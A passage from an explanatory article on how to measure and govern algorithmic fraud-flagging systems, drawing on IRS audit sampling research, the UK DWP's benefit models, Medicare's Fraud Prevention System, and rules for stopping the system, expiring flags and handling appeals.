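| Third | 4,160 | 200 | 4.8 times | 13.9 times |
| Fourth | 5,050 | 100 | 2.0 times | 8.3 times |
| Fifth | 9,950 | 50 | 0.5 times | 4.6 times |
| Never flagged | 79,250 | 50 | 0.06 times | – |

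The operator can fill in the first five rows from its ordinary investigations if it stores each claim's score with the result. The comparison with chance is less certain than it looks in the table, because it depends on a sample of 1,000 with only ten frauds. The 4.6 could be anything from 2.5 to 9.5. This uncertainty affects every row equally, though, so the fifth band would still be far worse than the others.

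### Tax audits that also measure evasion

Random checks use time that staff could spend on suspicious cases. Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, measured how much this loses, using the results of random audits by the IRS from 2006 to 2014. Because the IRS had already audited all these returns, the researchers could see what different ways of choosing among them would have found.

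Each method could pick 600 returns a year from a pool of more than 10,000, and it received the results a year later. It also had to estimate the average underpayment across the whole pool. The researchers repeated the test 20 times with different subsets of the data. "Greedy" selection always takes the returns with the highest predicted underpayment.

Adaptive bin sampling sorts tax returns into bands by predicted underpayment. It picks bands at random, favoring the riskier ones, then picks a return at random from each chosen band. Since every return has a known chance of selection, the IRS can weight the results to represent the whole pool. For example, if a return had a one in 50 chance of an audit, its result counts 50 times.

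| Method | Underpaid tax found | Average error in the estimate | Spread between runs | Audits that found under $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | $43.6m | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Greedy, with some random audits | $41.3m | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Adaptive bin sampling | $41.5m | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| All random | $12.7m | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

Adaptive sampling found about 5% less money than greedy selection, a difference that could be due to chance. Its estimates were almost exactly right on average. Auditing at random would have found less than a third as much money and troubled many more people who owed almost nothing.

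However, an agency that runs the process only once could get an estimate that is far off, even from a method that is right on average. A single estimate from adaptive sampling would typically be off by about 31%. Another version of adaptive sampling had a smaller spread, 24.5%, but found $1 million less. Combining the average error with the spread gives about 19% for greedy selection and 10% for greedy selection with some random audits. Henderson and colleagues reject that last method for many public uses because nothing guarantees that its estimates are unbiased, but an agency with no legal or policy requirement for unbiased estimates could reasonably choose it.

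The IRS already has a simpler protection against feedback. It audits about 15,000 returns a year at random, in addition to those it selects as suspicious, and trains its main risk score only on the random audits, so the score's own selections don't affect its training. But Henderson and colleagues report that the number of random audits has been falling and that there is pressure to cut it further. Critics object to the burden these audits put on honest taxpayers.

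### Britain's housing benefit flags

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) used an algorithm to flag housing benefit claims at high risk of fraud or error. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 738* collects news reports from 2024 that over 200,000 people had been wrongly investigated. Over three years, two-thirds of the claims the algorithm flagged were legitimate, and it performed worse than it had in its pilot.

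If the 200,000 were two-thirds of the flags, there were about 300,000 flags, of which about 100,000 were correct. That precision of one in three is more than twice that of the worked example. It could be good if random checks found errors in one claim in 20, but poor if they found errors in one in four. The reports don't give the error rate from random checks. "Error" here also includes honest mistakes. The reports do show why a pilot isn't enough, since claims, claimants and caseworkers change and an operator has to keep measuring after launch.

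### The Universal Credit advances model

DWP compares its Universal Credit advances model with a control group, which many operators don't do, but the comparison is hard to interpret. According to DWP's fairness assessment, the control group contains equal numbers of high-risk and low-risk requests, drawn at random from each category. DWP compares the share of fraud among requests the model rated high-risk with the share in this mixed group, and finds the model 2.9 times more effective.

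Taken literally, that is impossible. Half of the control group comes from the high-risk requests, so its fraud rate should be at least half that of the high-risk requests, and the ratio can't be above 2 except by chance. In the worked example, such a mixed group would make the model look 1.97 times better than the control, when it is 13.9 times better than random selection. DWP may have weighted the control group to match all requests, which would be right, but the assessment doesn't mention it. Anyone checking the figure should ask for the weights, and could start with DWP's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026), which sent MPs an assessment of the model's effectiveness.

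The low-risk half of the control group should also give DWP a rough idea of how much fraud the model misses. Yet Schofield (2025), then the department's top official, told MPs in *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing* that DWP has no formal programme of random checks to measure what share of advance requests are fraudulent, and instead infers the level from wider fraud statistics. DWP does better on its main benefits. The National Audit Office (NAO), which audits government spending, lists in its *DWP Report on Accounts* (2026) six benefits, including Universal Credit itself, that the department measured this year by statistical sampling.

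Without such a measurement for advances, the model's direct savings of less than £1.7 million a year are hard to judge. DWP estimates the remaining fraud and error at between nothing and £60 million a year, so the model could have been stopping anywhere from less than 3% to nearly all, by value, of the fraud left for it and the other controls to find.

The fairness figures have a similar weakness. Claimants aged 55 to 65 were 2.8 times as likely to be flagged as those aged 35 to 44, but their flags were only 58% as likely to be correct, a clear sign that the system over-flagged the older group. Non-UK nationals were 2.27 times as likely to be flagged as UK nationals, but their flags were about as likely to be correct, which makes the disparity less damning. However, the figures would look the same if caseworkers were more willing to refuse non-UK nationals, because DWP counts every refusal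 as a correct flag.

### DWP's defence and its critics in Parliament

DWP argues that it can't ignore people who try to steal public money, and that checking everyone would delay every honest claimant. Before it had the model and its other data-driven controls, it required all claimants to attend an appointment in person to get an advance. A model that spares most people that appointment helps them, even if its flags are often wrong. The department adds that a person always makes the decision, and that anyone whose request is refused can apply again. It withholds many details because it believes fraudsters could use them.

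Critics accept the need to fight fraud but doubt that this tool is proportionate. Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, who chairs the Public Accounts Committee, told Trendall in April 2026 that the case showed why departments must be "upfront and transparent" about machine learning. Amnesty International told the committee that DWP may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination" because it lacks the data to check for race or gender bias.

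The same committee also wants more fraud analytics. Global Government Forum's *UK government use of data analytics to tackle fraud ‘underdeveloped’, say MPs* (2026) reports the committee's finding that these methods remain underdeveloped across government, which loses an estimated £55 billion to £81 billion a year to fraud and error. At that scale, even a weak model could save more than it costs. But flagging claimants can't address some of the losses, such as those caused by staff mistakes. In February the committee told DWP to do more about its own staff's mistakes, according to Dunton's *DWP urged to target staff mistakes in fraud-and-error crackdown* (2026).

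In October an MP asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation each year and what proportion investigators had upheld. DWP replied, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), that it doesn't use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". That can be literally true of the advances model, which sends requests to staff who decide on payments. DWP gave no figures for referrals or results. It said benefit fraud had fallen to 2.2%, from a peak of 3.0% in 2021–22, but this overall rate doesn't measure what any one tool contributed.

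IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reports that DWP is testing a model to choose existing Universal Credit claims for its Targeted Case Reviews. According to NAO's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025), these reviews found mistakes in 20% of the claims they covered in 2024–25, below the 24% DWP had expected. They still saved an estimated £581 million over three years, more than expected. A new model can raise the 20% hit rate at most fivefold, and may raise it much less. Choosing some of the reviews at random would show how much the model helps.

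### Medicare's certified savings

Operators can still inflate a system's results when it is measured by money instead of flags, because they can choose which money to count. Medicare uses a Fraud Prevention System to find suspicious claims, and Congress required the health department's inspector general to certify the system's savings.

For 2014, the system's third full year of reporting, CMS announced that it had identified or prevented $454 million in improper payments, a return of $10 for every dollar spent. The inspector general certified that sum only as "unadjusted" savings. HHS OIG's *The Fraud Prevention System Increased Recovery and Prevention of Improper Medicare Payments* put the adjusted savings, the part that CMS could reasonably expect to prevent or recover, at $133.2 million, or 29% of the announced sum. This reduced the return to $2.84 for every dollar spent.

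At $2.84 returned per dollar spent, the system still more than paid for itself, and Fierce Healthcare reported that certified savings had grown from $54.2 million the year before. But a manager choosing between this system and more human investigators could easily make a different choice at 2.84 to one than at ten to one.

The gap between identified and adjusted savings was widest for demands that doctors and hospitals repay money, and for cases sent to law enforcement. A later HHS OIG review found that adjusted savings for these were only about 10% of the identified amount. The identified amount includes all of a $1 million demand, even if the company that owes it has closed and will never pay.

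CMS kept publishing identified savings, the larger figure. Its *Fraud Prevention System Return on Investment* reported $654.8 million in identified savings for 2015 and a return of about 11.5 to one. If the same share was recoverable as in 2014, the return was nearer 3.4 to one. The total also included savings from investigations that the system had merely "expedited, augmented, or corroborated". Investigators might have recovered some of that money without the system.

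Wrong flags can inflate savings too, because refusing an honest claim saves money until someone reverses the refusal. In its first-year report to Congress, *Fraud Prevention System* (2012), CMS said it was considering correcting for legitimate services and for claims that providers won back on appeal.

### What each measure shows

The OECD's *Countering Fraud in Social Benefit Programmes* advises governments to measure a baseline level of fraud, then judge each control against it. Most of the metrics below need such a baseline or a random sample, and an operator can get better results on any of them without improving the system.

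| Measure | What it shows | How an operator can game it |
|---|---|---|
| Flags raised | How much work and intrusion the system causes | Lower the cut-off, follow more links, or count one household several times |
| Recall | The share of targets the system finds | Flag nearly everyone, or count only the targets already on record |
| Precision | The share of flags that are right | Flag only the obvious cases, widen the definition of fraud, or let staff confirm doubtful cases |
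| Marginal precision | Whether the latest loosening was worthwhile | Report one wide band, so that its better flags hide the worst ones |
| Overturn rate | How many contested decisions were wrong | Make appeals difficult, or settle weak cases before a ruling |
| Harm to the wrongly flagged | What false flags cost people in money, time and distress | Report a median, or leave out people who gave up their claims |
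| Confirmed savings | Money the operator actually kept or recovered | Count demands as recoveries, claim credit for other work, or leave out costs |

DWP's median delay of one extra day would be the same even if a tenth of the honest claimants it flagged had waited a month. An operator should also publish the longest delays and the number of people who withdrew.

The overturn rate is the easiest of these to misread because it leaves out decisions that nobody appealed. Michigan discovered most of its wrong fraud findings by rechecking such cases. An operator can do this on a small scale by having independent staff redo a random sample of uncontested decisions each year.

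### Rules for stopping

People who have spent years building a system will usually find a reason to keep it running. An operator should therefore decide before launch which results would make it raise the cut-off, pause the system or close it. Amsterdam's pilot gave the city grounds to shelve Smart Check, but by then the city had spent about half a million euros. DWP says it retrains its advances model after "a significant reduction in performance", but hasn't said how large a reduction counts as significant.

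In the worked example, a flag was worth raising if it had at least a 4% chance of being right. The operator could test each new band of scores on 1,000 randomly chosen flags. At 4% precision, these should include about 40 frauds. The operator then has to decide who gets the benefit of the doubt:

- It could close the band if it finds fewer than 30 frauds. A band with 2% precision would fail this test about 98% of the time, and one with exactly 4% would fail about one time in 25 through bad luck.
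- It could keep the band open only if it finds at least 51 frauds. The third band in the earlier table, with a precision of 4.8%, is worth having but would fail this test about two times in three.

The first rule suits flags that lead to a quick look at a file, because closing a band by mistake would miss real frauds, while keeping one open by mistake would do little harm. The second suits flags that freeze a payment. Either way, the operator should set the date of the test in advance, as well as the number. If it checks the results every week and closes a band at the first bad result, it will eventually close a good one by chance.

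Some events should pause the system at once, such as the number of flags doubling in a week. A software fault is a more likely cause than a sudden rise in crime, and staff should check a sample of the flags before anyone acts on the rest. A cap on the number of flags limits the damage in the meantime. Whoever can order a pause should not have a budget, bonus or contract that depends on the flags.

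Stopping a useful system also does harm, because some fraudsters or attackers will then go unnoticed. If random checks continue after the system stops, they will show whether fraud is rising, and the operator can restart the system if it is.

### Letting old flags expire

A flag that nobody confirms should lapse after a fixed time. Suppose the operator screens the same people every year and wrongly flags a random 5% of the honest ones each time. If flags never expire, 23% of honest people will have at least one after five years and 40% after ten. Real systems tend to flag the same people repeatedly, so that share would grow more slowly, but those people would collect several flags each. A caseworker might then mistake five wrong flags based on the same fact for five pieces of evidence.

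If flags last one year, only 5% of honest people have one at any time. The operator should renew a flag only for new evidence, since rerunning the same model on the same file will usually produce the same result. The operator can keep the score and outcome, without the person's name, for its auditors. Expiry makes it harder to spot fraud that becomes visible only over several years, so serious cases under active investigation need an exception, with a named person responsible for it.

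Letting flags expire protects people from old suspicions but doesn't correct the training data, so the operator still needs a random sample. In the simulation by Ensign and colleagues, the feedback loop continued even though old records lost influence over time.

### Notice and appeal

Robert McDaniel, a 22-year-old from Chicago, learned he was on the police department's list of people at risk when a commander came to his home in late 2013 and warned him not to commit any further crimes. He could not have contested the listing before then because he did not know about it. Lum and Isaac report that he had no violent criminal record and no recent contact with the police.

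Once a flag leads to a refusal, a delay, a demand for documents or a visit, the person has a reason to know about it. If notice would endanger an investigation, the operator can postpone it until a set date. Telling every flagged person would often be pointless or harmful. Someone whose file a caseworker opened and closed within ten minutes has lost nothing, but might worry for weeks if told. A real fraudster could use the warning to move the money.

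A useful notice states the facts that led to the action, so that the person can correct any that are wrong. For example, a person can check "Your employer reported £300 for the week of 4 May" but not "our system identified a risk". The time limit for an appeal should start when the person receives the notice, and the operator should keep paying during an appeal unless it has strong evidence of fraud. Some fraudsters will appeal just to keep being paid, and the operator has to count that as a cost.

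The operator also needs to know which appeals began with a flag. DWP has no separate appeals process for its model, but it could record the source of each case, hide that record from caseworkers, and later match it to the result of any appeal. It could then calculate an overturn rate for the cases the model flagged, without influencing anyone's decision.
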